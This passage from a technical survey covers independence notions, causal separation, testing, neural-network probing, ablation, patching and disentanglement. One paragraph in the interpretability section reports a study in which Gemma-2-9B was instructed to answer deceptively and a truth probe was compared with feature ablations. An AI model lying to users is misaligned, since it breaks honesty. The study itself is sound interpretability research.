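Garrabrant also left open whether a computer could always decide if a given order follows from a given list of independences. Checking every model isn't an option, because there is no known limit on how many hidden factors might matter. It may also be possible to infer order without using independence. A model with ten two-valued factors has only ten probabilities to adjust, whereas an arbitrary distribution over a thousand outcomes has 999. The distributions that fit the model are therefore a small subset of all possible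 ones, and the shape of that subset could carry information about the factors.

### Infinitely many possibilities

The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues covers only finite spaces. With infinitely many factors, there may be no smallest set that determines a variable. In an endless series of coin tosses, for example, the first million tosses don't affect whether heads comes up only finitely many times, so any set of tosses that determines the answer can be made smaller.

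Mayer extends the theory to infinitely many factors and continuous values by starting from a reference distribution in which the factors are independent, and considering only distributions that assign probability zero to the same events. For example, if the reference distribution makes every toss in an infinite sequence of coin tosses fair, heads comes up infinitely often with probability 1. The variable recording whether heads comes up infinitely often then counts as a constant, and its history is empty.

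In a finite space, variation independence among the remaining states is enough to ensure that two groups of factors stay statistically independent after someone learns a fact, but Mayer constructs a continuous example where it isn't enough. Each value of the known variable leaves four possible points, at the corners of a rectangle, so every remaining combination can occur. But three corners have equal weight and the fourth has slightly less (15/16 as much in one version), so the two coordinates are dependent. Mayer's definition instead requires the factors to be conditionally independent under the reference distribution.

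### Separation for systems of equations

Other researchers have kept graphs but adapted them to exact relations. Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to graphs in which some variables are functions of their direct causes, and called the result D-separation, with a capital D. Garrabrant and colleagues note that D-separation still fails for the faulty display. Mayer adds that it doesn't take account of which functions relate the variables, whereas a factored space does.

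*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) uses graphs that have nodes for equations as well as variables. The rule for these graphs, B-separation, treats a variable as known if its equations determine it from variables that are already known, even when it is at the end of a path. Once the measurements are known, so is the mean, and every path from the mean to the display is blocked. Mooij proves that B-separated variables are statistically independent if the system's external inputs are independent, every combination of their values is possible, and the equations have a unique solution.

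B-separation uses only which variables appear in which equations and the order in which the equations can be solved, so it misses some independences that depend on the details of the equations. For example, the first coin and the parity together determine the second coin, so the second coin's history given them is empty in the factored space. B-separation still treats the second coin as unknown because it is an external input.

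### Changing a variable that depends on others

Exact relations also make interventions ambiguous. The effect of changing the parity, for example, may depend on which coin is turned over. Under Garrabrant's criterion, changing a variable has a definite meaning if its value reveals every factor in its history. The first coin meets this criterion, but the parity does not, because its value doesn't reveal how each coin landed.

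A weaker condition is often enough. Many lists of measurements have the same mean, so setting the mean to 5 doesn't specify which measurements to imagine. But the display is structurally independent of the measurements given the mean, so for questions about the display, we can imagine any list with a mean of 5.

Mooij finds a different ambiguity in a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level is steady, the outflow equals the inflow. The outflow and the size of the drain determine the pressure at the drain, and the pressure and gravity determine the depth. One way to hold the depth at a chosen level is to cut down the side of the tub so that it overflows at that height. The flow through the drain then depends on the depth instead of the tap. Another way is to seal the tub at that height and fill it completely, which keeps the outflow equal to the inflow. Both interventions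 set the depth to the same value, but they replace different equations and have different effects. Mooij therefore specifies each intervention by the equation it replaces as well as the variable and its new value.

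## Which of these properties implies which?

When nothing is known about other variables, d-separation implies the other four properties. Structural independence implies variation independence and statistical independence, but almost none of the other possible implications hold.

To compare these properties in a setting where they all make sense, we assume finitely many independent factors, each with finitely many possible values, and fixed equations that compute every variable from the factors and other variables. Every combination of factor values is a possible state. The causal graph includes the factors, and its arrows show what each variable directly depends on. "No effect" means that setting X from outside does not change Y in any individual case.

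The table shows whether the property on the left guarantees the one at the top. Where it doesn't, the entry names a counterexample.

| If X and Y have this | Variation independence | Statistical independence | No effect of X on Y | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation independence | – | no (faulty copy) | no (coin and parity) | no (coin and parity) | no (coin and parity) |
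| Statistical independence | only within the support | – | no (coin and parity) | no (coin and parity) | no (coin and parity) |
| No effect of X on Y | no (two screens) | no (two screens) | – | no (two screens) | no (two screens) |
| d-separation | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Structural independence | yes | yes | no (lamp) | no (lamp) | – |

### The implications that hold

D-separation implies structural independence. Suppose X and Y are d-separated but both depend on some factor. Then a path leads backwards along the arrows from X to that factor and forwards to Y. (If the two halves meet before reaching the factor, we can switch from one to the other where they meet.) This path has no collider, so nothing blocks it, which contradicts d-separation. X and Y therefore have no factors in common, which makes them structurally independent.

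D-separation rules out a series of arrows from X to Y, so setting X can't change Y. *Agent Incentives* (2021) states this as a lemma for every set of equations compatible with the graph.

Structural independence implies variation independence. Suppose X = x in some state s, and Y = y in some state t. Let u match s on every factor in the history of X and match t on all other factors. Every combination of factor values is a state, so u is a state. X = x in u because u matches s on every factor that determines X. The histories of X and Y are disjoint, so u also matches t on every factor that determines Y, and Y = y in u. Any value of X can therefore occur with any value of Y.

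Structural independence implies statistical independence because X and Y are functions of separate groups of independent factors.

But structural independence doesn't rule out an effect. In an earlier example, a lamp lights only when a switch and a coin disagree, and someone always sets the switch to match the coin. The lamp never lights, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of the switch. The switch still affects the lamp, because flipping it without looking at the coin can turn the lamp on.

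The larger factored space that Garrabrant and colleagues build from a graph avoids this problem, because it has factors even for combinations of causes that never arise. However, it also contains states in which the lamp is wired differently, and any two variables in the graph are variation independent over this space. Whether variation independence is informative therefore depends on which equations we treat as fixed.

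### From probabilities to possibilities

If X and Y are statistically independent and discrete, they have factorized support. When x and y each have positive probability, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) is also positive. The same argument works for continuous variables, with small regions in place of single values. It follows that if two independent coins always agree, neither can be random, because if each could land both ways, they would sometimes disagree. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (Richardson, Peters and Halpern, 2025) uses this result.

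The argument covers only values with positive probability. Independence therefore guarantees that the values that actually occur are compatible, but not that all possible values are. In the restaurant with different menus at lunch and dinner, cake is the only dessert available at both. If every diner orders cake, the dessert is constant, so it is statistically independent of the main course. But the menus still make it impossible to have fruit with steak or cheese with soup.

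In the other direction, variation independence doesn't imply statistical independence. Suppose a device copies a fair coin but gets 20% of its copies wrong.

| | Copy shows 0 | Copy shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coin shows 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All four combinations can occur, but the correlation is 0.6.

The other counterexamples in the top two rows use two fair coins. The first coin and the parity of the two are variation independent and statistically independent, but turning over the first coin always changes the parity. If "no effect" instead means no change in the distribution, the hospital where sicker patients get higher doses is a counterexample, because the drug works but dose and recovery are independent in the records.

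### Occurring together and being set separately

Two screens at a railway station get their information from the same computer, and in normal operation they always show the same message, either "on time" or "delayed". If an engineer disconnects one screen and changes its message by hand, the other doesn't change. Neither screen affects the other, yet they are neither variation independent nor statistically independent. They aren't d-separated or structurally independent either, because the computer is a common cause. Work on disentanglement derives factorized support from causal separation only by also assuming positivity, which these screens violate.

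Two values can occur together if the undisturbed system can reach a state that has both, but whether someone can set them separately depends on what happens when part of the system is overridden. The screens can be set separately, but they always match unless someone intervenes. The first coin and the parity, by contrast, occur in every combination, but nobody can turn over the first coin without changing the parity unless they also turn over the second.

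### What happens when we learn something

Learning a third variable can destroy or create any of these properties, although for "no effect" this depends on which version we mean.

| Property | Learning can destroy it | Learning can create it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation independence | two coins, once we know their parity | main course and dessert, once we know the sitting |
| Statistical independence | two coins, once we know their parity | Cheryl's bananas and migraines, once we know whether she has the deficiency |
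| d-separation | two coins, once we know their parity | sprinkler and rain, once we know the season |
| Structural independence | two coins, once we know their parity | sprinkler and rain, once we know the season |
| No effect in distribution | first coin on parity, once we know the second coin | umbrella on getting wet, once we know that it isn't raining |

If X has no effect on Y in any individual case, it has no effect in any selection of those cases. But selecting cases can remove an effect, as selecting only dry days does in the umbrella example.

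The "yes" entries in the first table also hold given a third variable, except that d-separation no longer rules out an effect. For example, rain affects slipping even though the two are d-separated given the state of the pavement. For variation independence, the cut-and-paste argument still works because, by the definition of a history, the remaining states form a product of two parts.

### The rules they share

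Constantinou and Dawid list five rules for irrelevance and call any relation that satisfies them a separoid. Each rule can include background knowledge, Z, which stays the same unless the rule explicitly changes it.

1. Symmetry: if Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
2. Once we know Y, Y itself is irrelevant to X.
3. Decomposition: if Y is irrelevant to X, so is any part or function of Y.
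4. Weak union: if Y is irrelevant to X, it remains irrelevant after we learn part of it.
5. Contraction: if Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X once we know Y, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X.

The proofs for probabilities and for ranges are often the same apart from notation. For contraction, the two premises give P(x | w, y, z) = P(x | y, z) = P(x | z). Replacing each probability with the corresponding range of X proves the rule for variation independence. Dawid and Studený, in *Conditional products*, give a general reason for the similarity. They start from an operation that combines two objects while preserving as much independence as possible, and show that a few axioms for it imply the usual rules of independence. The approach covers probabilities, sets of possible values and several kinds of graph.

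Anything that follows from the five rules alone therefore holds for every separoid. Suppose five people pass a message along a line, and each hears only the person before them. The rules imply that if we know what the second and fourth people said, what the first and fifth said is irrelevant to what the third said. This is true whether "irrelevant" means that the probabilities stay the same or only that the same words remain possible.

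### Intersection and composition

Two further rules separate the notions.

| Notion | Separoid rules | Intersection | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation independence | all | can fail | can fail |
| Statistical independence | all | can fail | can fail |
| Structural independence | all | can fail | holds |
| d-separation | all | holds | holds |
| No effect in any individual case | not symmetry, and others only in part | holds | holds |

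Composition is the property that if Y and W are each irrelevant to X, then they are jointly irrelevant to X. In one-time pad encryption, neither the key nor the encrypted text alone gives any information about the message, but together they reveal it, so composition fails for statistical independence. It also fails for variation independence, since the key and the encrypted text together leave only one possible message. Composition holds for structural independence because the history of a pair contains only factors from its members' histories. It holds for d-separation because any path from X to the pair ends at one of its members.

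The intersection property is that if Y is irrelevant to X once we know Z, and Z is irrelevant to X once we know Y, then Y and Z together are irrelevant to X. This fails when X, Y and Z are identical copies of a coin toss. Once we know either Y or Z, the other adds nothing about X, but Y and Z together determine X completely.

Many textbooks and papers guarantee intersection by assuming that every combination of values has positive probability. San Martín, Mouchart and Rolin (2005), in *Ignorable Common Information, Null Sets and Basu's First Theorem*, show that this assumption is much stronger than necessary. Intersection holds if Y and Z share no information, meaning that no non-trivial fact can be worked out from Y alone and also from Z alone.

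Suppose tips at the restaurant depend only on the sitting, and the restaurant stops serving cake at lunch. Either the main course or the dessert is now enough to identify the sitting. Someone who knows one learns nothing more about the tip from the other, but the two together are still informative about it, so intersection fails.

The intersection rule can't fail when cake is on both menus. If both of its premises held, the distribution of tips given a main course would equal the distribution given any dessert served with it. Soup goes with cake, and cake goes with steak, so soup and steak would have the same distribution of tips. Similar steps link every dish on the menu, so neither course would give any information about the tip. The rule holds here even though 4 of the 12 combinations never occur. San Martín and colleagues give an example in which it holds with half of the 20 combinations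 missing.

When Y and Z have common information, a weaker conclusion still holds for both statistical and variation independence. Y and Z together are irrelevant to X once we know that common information, which in the restaurant example is the sitting.

D-separation always satisfies intersection, so no graph could represent the earlier example of the measurements, their mean and the faulty display. Structural independence can represent that example because it doesn't have to satisfy intersection.

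### Rules for "no effect"

The relation "X has no effect on Y" isn't symmetric, so it is not a separoid. *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (Bonet, 2013) studies a strict version, in which X has no effect on Y if changing X never changes Y, whichever other variables are held fixed. Under this definition, holding more variables fixed can't create an effect, whereas conditioning on more variables can make independent variables dependent. For example, two independent coin flips become dependent once we learn whether the number of heads is even.

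Composition holds for the strict version because we can change one variable and then the other, and Y stays the same at each step. It fails for the usual definition of no effect in distribution. If Y is the parity of two fair coin flips, setting one coin leaves Y's distribution unchanged, but setting both determines Y.

Decomposition can fail in the strict version. Suppose a light works only if a wall switch and a master switch are both on, and the master switch is always off. Flipping the wall switch changes neither the light nor the master switch, so it has no effect on the pair. But it does have an effect on the light alone, because it would change the light if someone held the master switch on. The claim about the pair doesn't rule this out, since there the master switch is an outcome and isn't held fixed. Bonet proves only a weaker form of the rule, with an extra premise. In this example,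 the premise would be that the wall switch has no effect on the light when the master switch is held fixed.

*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) describes an assumption called stability, which resembles faithfulness. Under stability, if a variable has no effect on another variable's distribution, this stays true whatever the model's probabilities are. Six axioms that Galles and Pearl published in 1997 then completely characterize "no effect" in this sense, and they match the rules for blocking directed paths in a graph.

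### Mixing random and non-random variables

Ordinary statistical independence can't express a claim such as "the recovery rate is the same whether we observe a treatment or impose it". Recovery is random, but the regime, meaning whether we observe or impose the treatment, may have no probability distribution. Constantinou and Dawid's extended conditional independence allows both kinds of variable in one statement. A random variable X is independent of the regime given Z if a single conditional distribution of X given Z is correct in every regime.

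Cheryl's bananas show how this works. The three regimes are leaving her alone, making her eat a banana and making her go without. Her migraines are not independent of the regime given whether she eats a banana, because migraines are more common on days when she chose the banana than on days when someone made her eat it. But two other statements are true:

- Her migraines are independent of the regime given both the banana and the deficiency. The probability is 0.9 with the deficiency and 0.1 without it in every regime.
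- Her deficiency is independent of the regime. It always has probability 0.2.

Together, the two statements imply that the probability of a migraine if a person is made to eat a banana is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Someone who accepts both can therefore calculate the effect of bananas from ordinary records, without an experiment, as long as the records show who has the deficiency.

The meaning of a statement depends on which regimes it covers. If we compared only the two interventions, one regime would have only banana days and the other would have none, so a single rule for the probability of a migraine with and without a banana would always fit both. Migraines would therefore be independent of the regime given the banana, however strongly bananas caused them. To say that bananas have no effect on the probability of a migraine, we have to say that migraines are independent of which intervention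 takes place, without conditioning on the banana.

Constantinou and Dawid prove versions of all five separoid rules for statements whose first variable is random. Symmetry holds only when we condition on the regime, so each of the other rules has a mirror image that needs its own proof. They left the mirror image of weak union open in general, but it holds if there are countably many regimes, if all the random variables are discrete, or if one regime gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in any other regime. With countably many regimes, we can treat the regime as random and use the ordinary rules, because any positive probabilities for the regimes give the same answers.

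They also define two non-random settings as independent given a random result if the settings are variation independent among the regimes that could have produced that result. Suppose an experimenter sets temperature and pressure to low or high, and an explosion is possible unless both are low. The settings are variation independent beforehand, but not after an explosion, which rules out the combination of low temperature and low pressure.

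*Transitional Conditional Independence* (Forré, 2021) defines independence by requiring a single rule for all regimes. Forré points out that checking ordinary independence within each regime separately would make every independence claim about the regime trivially true, because the regime is constant within itself and a constant is independent of everything. The definition is also deliberately asymmetric. In one example, two coins have the same unknown bias and a third coin is fair. The fair coin is independent of the first biased coin in Forré's sense, because its probabilities are the same whatever the first coin shows and whatever the bias is. The first biased coin is not independent of the fair coin, because its probabilities change with the bias.

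## What evidence can show that each property holds?

One observation can settle some claims about two variables, while no amount of data can settle others.

| Property | What can refute it | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation independence | a rule or proof that excludes some combination | an observed case of every combination |
| Statistical independence | a dependence too strong to be chance | an upper bound on the dependence |
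| No effect of X on Y | an experiment in which changing X changes Y | an upper bound on the effect, for the values tried |
| Structural independence | a factor that affects both variables | a complete trace of what each variable depends on |

### Looking for combinations

A single waterbird on land proves that the combination is possible, provided that the label is correct. Not observing a combination is weaker evidence that it is impossible. Suppose no fruit comes with any of 300 steak orders at a restaurant. If 1% of steak orders included fruit, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it could still be 1 in 1,000. The 300 must all be steak orders, placed independently and under the conditions of interest. For example, we can learn little about other evenings from orders placed on an evening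 when the kitchen had run out of fruit.

Showing that a combination is impossible requires a reason it can't occur, such as a menu that excludes it, a program that rejects it, or a mathematical proof. For example, a baseline risk of 0.9 can't be combined with a risk difference of 0.3, because the resulting risk would be 1.2.

Observing every combination also becomes impractical when there are many variables. Twenty two-valued variables have over a million combinations, so a sample of 100,000 must miss more than 90% of them. Researchers who want factorized support therefore use scores that measure how close a sample comes to it.

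### Testing for dependence

A permutation test is a simple check for statistical independence. The researcher measures the dependence between two columns of data, shuffles one column many times, and counts how often the shuffled data show at least as much dependence as the original. If this almost never happens, independence is a poor explanation of the data. The test has a guaranteed limit on its false alarm rate, however the two variables are distributed.

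A test that detects no dependence doesn't establish independence, because a weak enough dependence produces nearly the same data. Reporting how strong the dependence could be is more informative. If 1,000 records have a correlation of 0.01, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.07. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the purpose. For the two safety checks that each missed 1 case in 100, a correlation of 0.07 meant about eight times as many joint misses as independence would predict.

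In that example, it would be better to estimate an upper limit on the second check's miss rate for cases the first check missed. If the second check catches all of 300 such cases, that rate is probably below 1%. Collecting those 300 would take about 30,000 dangerous cases. Variables with more than two values can also have a small correlation and still be dependent, as can happen when one is the square of the other.

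Conditional independence is much harder to test. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution with a density where this independence holds. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the test then has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given conditional dependence, however strong it is and however large the sample, so it does no better than rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

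To see the difficulty, suppose the distant decimal places of Z contain a coded copy of X. Z then determines X, so X and Y are independent given Z. But to someone who doesn't know the code, X and Y seem to have a dependence that Z doesn't explain. Repeated values of Z would help, but a continuous variable almost never takes exactly the same value twice.

The result doesn't apply if Z takes only a few values, because a researcher can run an ordinary test within each value of Z and combine the results. Conditional independence is also testable if the distribution of X given Z is known, as it is when an experimenter sets X by a known random rule. Otherwise, the researcher must make an assumption about the data. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, and checking whether the two sets of prediction errors have zero covariance. The test is valid if both predictions improve quickly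 enough as the sample grows, which a researcher can often judge from knowledge of the subject. It can still miss a dependence that leaves the average covariance at zero.

### Testing for effects

The standard evidence for "no effect" is a randomized experiment. If a coin toss decides each patient's dose, the dose can't depend on how ill the patient is or on any other cause of recovery, even an unrecorded one. Any association between dose and recovery beyond chance is then due to the treatment. Park and Zhou's result implies that, within the experiment, the claim that dose has no effect on the distribution of recovery becomes a claim of statistical independence. Data can therefore bound the effect but can't show that it is exactly zero.

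The bound on the effect applies only to the doses and conditions tested. A trial that compares 10 mg with 20 mg can't reveal an effect that begins at 50 mg, or one that appears only with a second drug. The intervention must also change only the dose. If patients know which dose they received, their expectations may affect the outcome.

Without randomization, a researcher can compare patients of equal severity, but only if the records include severity. Hidden common causes are a particular problem for causal claims based on prediction. In one example from *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015), a measured feature of brain activity helps predict a person's response only because a hidden brain state affects both. In another, one feature causes a second, which causes the response. Adding the first feature to a model that already includes the second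 doesn't improve its predictions, even though the first is an indirect cause of the response.

### Checking the structure

The most direct way to confirm structural independence is to trace everything each variable depends on, through a program's code or a machine's wiring. The trace has to go back far enough to find any common source. Two alarms with separate sensors and software may share a power supply, and two language models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages. But two variables can share an input without both depending on it. A program that adds x and later subtracts it has x in its code, but its output doesn't depend on x.

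When inspection isn't possible, a researcher can vary the input distribution and check whether the independence persists. This works because only structural independence holds under every change to the factors' probabilities, as Garrabrant and colleagues proved.

Changing the second coin's probability of heads from 50% to 60% creates a correlation of −0.2 between the first coin and the parity of the two coins, which a researcher would detect about 80% of the time with 200 tosses. A change to 51% would take around 20,000 tosses to detect as reliably, so large changes make better tests. Changing only the first coin's bias would create no correlation. The researcher therefore has to vary every factor that might matter while keeping the factors independent of each other. Otherwise, a new dependence between the variables may come from dependence between the factors.

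### Information in a neural network

Neural networks make some of these experiments easier. A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, change one internal number in the second run, and compare the outputs. This tests for an effect in an individual case, which isn't possible with a coin toss.

The internal numbers that a network computes for a given input are called activations, and most networks compute them in a series of layers. Researchers study them with three common methods:

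- A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations.
- Ablation removes part of the activations, for example by setting it to zero.
- Patching replaces part of the activations with the corresponding part from a run on a different input.

An accurate probe shows that the activations and the property are statistically dependent. Ablation and patching are interventions, so they can show whether part of the activations affects the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the rich catalogue of information that probing has found in activations, and warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

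### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching in a 12-layer network that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into tiles. It has a set of activations for each tile and another for a summary position, from which it produces its answer. It learned to count one to ten shapes with 100% accuracy.

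For the patching experiments, Huang and Chang made pairs of images, such as one with two shapes and one with only the first of them. They then replaced the first shape's activations in one run with those from the other. Although that shape is the same in both images, patching in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2 when the activations came from the two-shape image, and from 2 to 1 when they came from the one-shape image. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the total count. The two methods disagreed in three places.

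| Activations | Could a probe recover the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with shapes, middle layers | only weakly | yes |
| Tiles with shapes, final layers | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary position, middle layers | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |

Huang and Chang suggest that the network collects information from the tiles in the middle layers and finishes by the final layers. In the final layers, the tiles still contain the count, but it no longer reaches the summary. In the middle layers, later steps may still overwrite whatever a researcher puts in the summary position. Huang and Chang consider this account preliminary, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

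The middle layers may still encode the count despite the weak probe results, because a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly. But the information there seems rough. When Huang and Chang patched one shape's activations from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose only to 2.

Large language models have a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a second network to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features both by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers. In a comparison of equal-sized sets, removing features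 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of the answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

Those changes didn't make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", regardless of which answer was correct. The features affected the output, but that doesn't mean they controlled whether the model lied. There is also a gap in the other direction. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, can produce the right answers even where the model's own output layer can't decode them.

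### What an ablation removes

Ablation is evidence about a piece of information only if it removes that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear probe on the language model BERT, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common answer. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at 94%. Removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, cut that accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the damage was specific to the part-of-speech directions.

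*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that it is not enough to remove only the single direction that a probe found, as many researchers do. Suppose a network stores the same bit in two places and the probe uses the first. Deleting the first copy disables that probe, but a new probe can use the second. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and does not change if it uses the second. Either way, the researcher has not learned whether the network needs the bit.

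Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking the parity of a string of bits. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Repeated removal of up to 100 of the 128 dimensions eliminated between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%. Removing only one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on the parity task and another involving permutations, so that result alone might suggest that the networks didn't use the information.

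In one run, though, no linear probe could recover the parity after removal, yet the network still solved the task. It may have stored the parity in a form that linear probes can't detect.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, and Usama and Chang concluded that the models contain this information but barely use it. Jiang's objection may apply here, since the models may have used other copies of it.

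A new probe can also succeed after an erasure because another property predicts the erased one. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if a researcher correctly deletes the part of the activations that represents number, a new probe can still infer number from the verb. Removing all information about number would require deleting the verb as well. Guerner and colleagues therefore evaluate an erasure after randomly pairing the part that represents number with the rest of the activations, so that the verb no longer predicts number.

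Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose that an intervention should be complete, meaning it fully changes the target property, and selective, meaning it leaves other properties alone. They tested interventions on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They used separate probes to check how each intervention changed the representation of both nouns. More complete interventions tended to be less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. Methods that replaced one value with another did better than those that tried to remove the property.

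Selective removal may sometimes be impossible. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could recover spatial information from one part of a model called BAGEL, but removing several directions at once had no specifically spatial effect. The paper concludes that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

### Activations the network never produces

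Patching combines part of one run with the rest of another, which may produce a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual coordinates is guaranteed to avoid this only if the set of natural activations contains every combination of the coordinates' values, meaning that the coordinates are jointly variation independent. Otherwise, a researcher can construct a missing combination by copying one coordinate at a time from natural runs.

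For example, suppose a network's activations are pairs of numbers that always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

Such a combination can produce a misleading result. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which four activations feed into three units. The network assigns the input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. To find out what distinguishes the classes, a researcher adds the average difference between A and B to an input from class B.

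| Input | Four activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A, second kind | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second kind | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network now classifies the input as A, but the change worked only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the researcher has found how the network normally recognizes class A.

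Grant and colleagues measured activations in language models and found that three common intervention methods all push them outside their natural range. This shift can't affect the output if later layers don't respond to it, but it could still mislead someone studying the steps in between. An intervention can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how unnatural the activations are and repeating the experiment in many contexts.

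Researchers have proposed several ways to detect or reduce the problem:

- *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations that are far from the average of normal runs, measured relative to their usual spread. Its default limit is a distance of 2. The right limit depends on the number of dimensions, since with 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates, ordinary points are typically at a distance of about 10.
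- *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the natural activations and moves along it. In problems such as finding the day four days after Monday, this gave more natural outputs than moving in a straight line.
- Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they search for the part of the activations to patch. It favours results close to the average of natural activations that represent the intended values. In an artificial task, this reduced a measure of the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of interventions still had the intended effect. They caution that being closer to natural activations reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

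The penalty requires natural examples of the intended combination. If two features always occur together, there are no natural examples of one without the other, and no experiment within the natural range can separate their effects. A researcher can look for new inputs that break the correlation, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach, which shows the animal without its usual background. A researcher can also create the missing combination artificially, as Guerner and colleagues do, but the network may then respond in a way that it never does in normal use.

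## Do disentangled factors have to be statistically independent?

Disentangled factors don't have to be statistically independent, although early methods assumed they did. A representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarize an input, such as an image. Researchers call it disentangled when each number or group of numbers corresponds to a separate factor behind the data. A robot that has to grasp an object could then use the numbers for shape and position and ignore the one for colour. Researchers disagree about what makes two factors "separate", and their definitions give different answers in some simple cases.

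### Rewarding independence

Most early methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks. The encoder turns each image into a short code, often of ten numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from the code. Training also pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution, usually one in which every number is an independent standard normal variable. The β-VAE, from 2017, strengthens this pull. It maximizes

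(quality of the reconstruction) − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the image, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for that image, p(z) is the fixed distribution, and KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE uses a larger value. The FactorVAE, from 2018, adds a penalty on total correlation instead. Total correlation extends mutual information to more than two variables, and is zero only when all the numbers in the code are jointly independent.

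In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that independence can't identify the right factors by itself. Their proof takes any set of independent continuous factors and scrambles them:

1. Rescale each factor separately so that it is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Rescale each one again so that it follows a standard normal distribution.
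3. Rotate the axes so that every new variable mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables stay independent under any rotation.
4. Undo the two rescalings.

The scrambled variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the original factors, but each scrambled variable depends on all the original factors. A decoder that first unscrambles its input would produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the images therefore can't determine which set of variables is the real one.

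The theorem leaves open whether real images and networks have some structure that favours the right answer. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that scored best on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model 81% of the time on the same data, but only 59% on different data.

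A VAE's encoder gives each image an average code and some random spread around it. Researchers normally use the averages, but most of the methods penalized dependence in codes sampled with the spread. As the penalty grew stronger, the averages generally became more correlated.

### When the real factors are correlated

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) argue that rewarding independence can favour the wrong factors when the true ones are correlated. Their example is that tall people tend to have long feet. They prove that if the true factors are dependent, but the variables in the model's code are independent under its fixed distribution, the model can match the data perfectly only with an entangled code. Rescaling dependent factors one at a time never makes them independent, so the code has to mix them.

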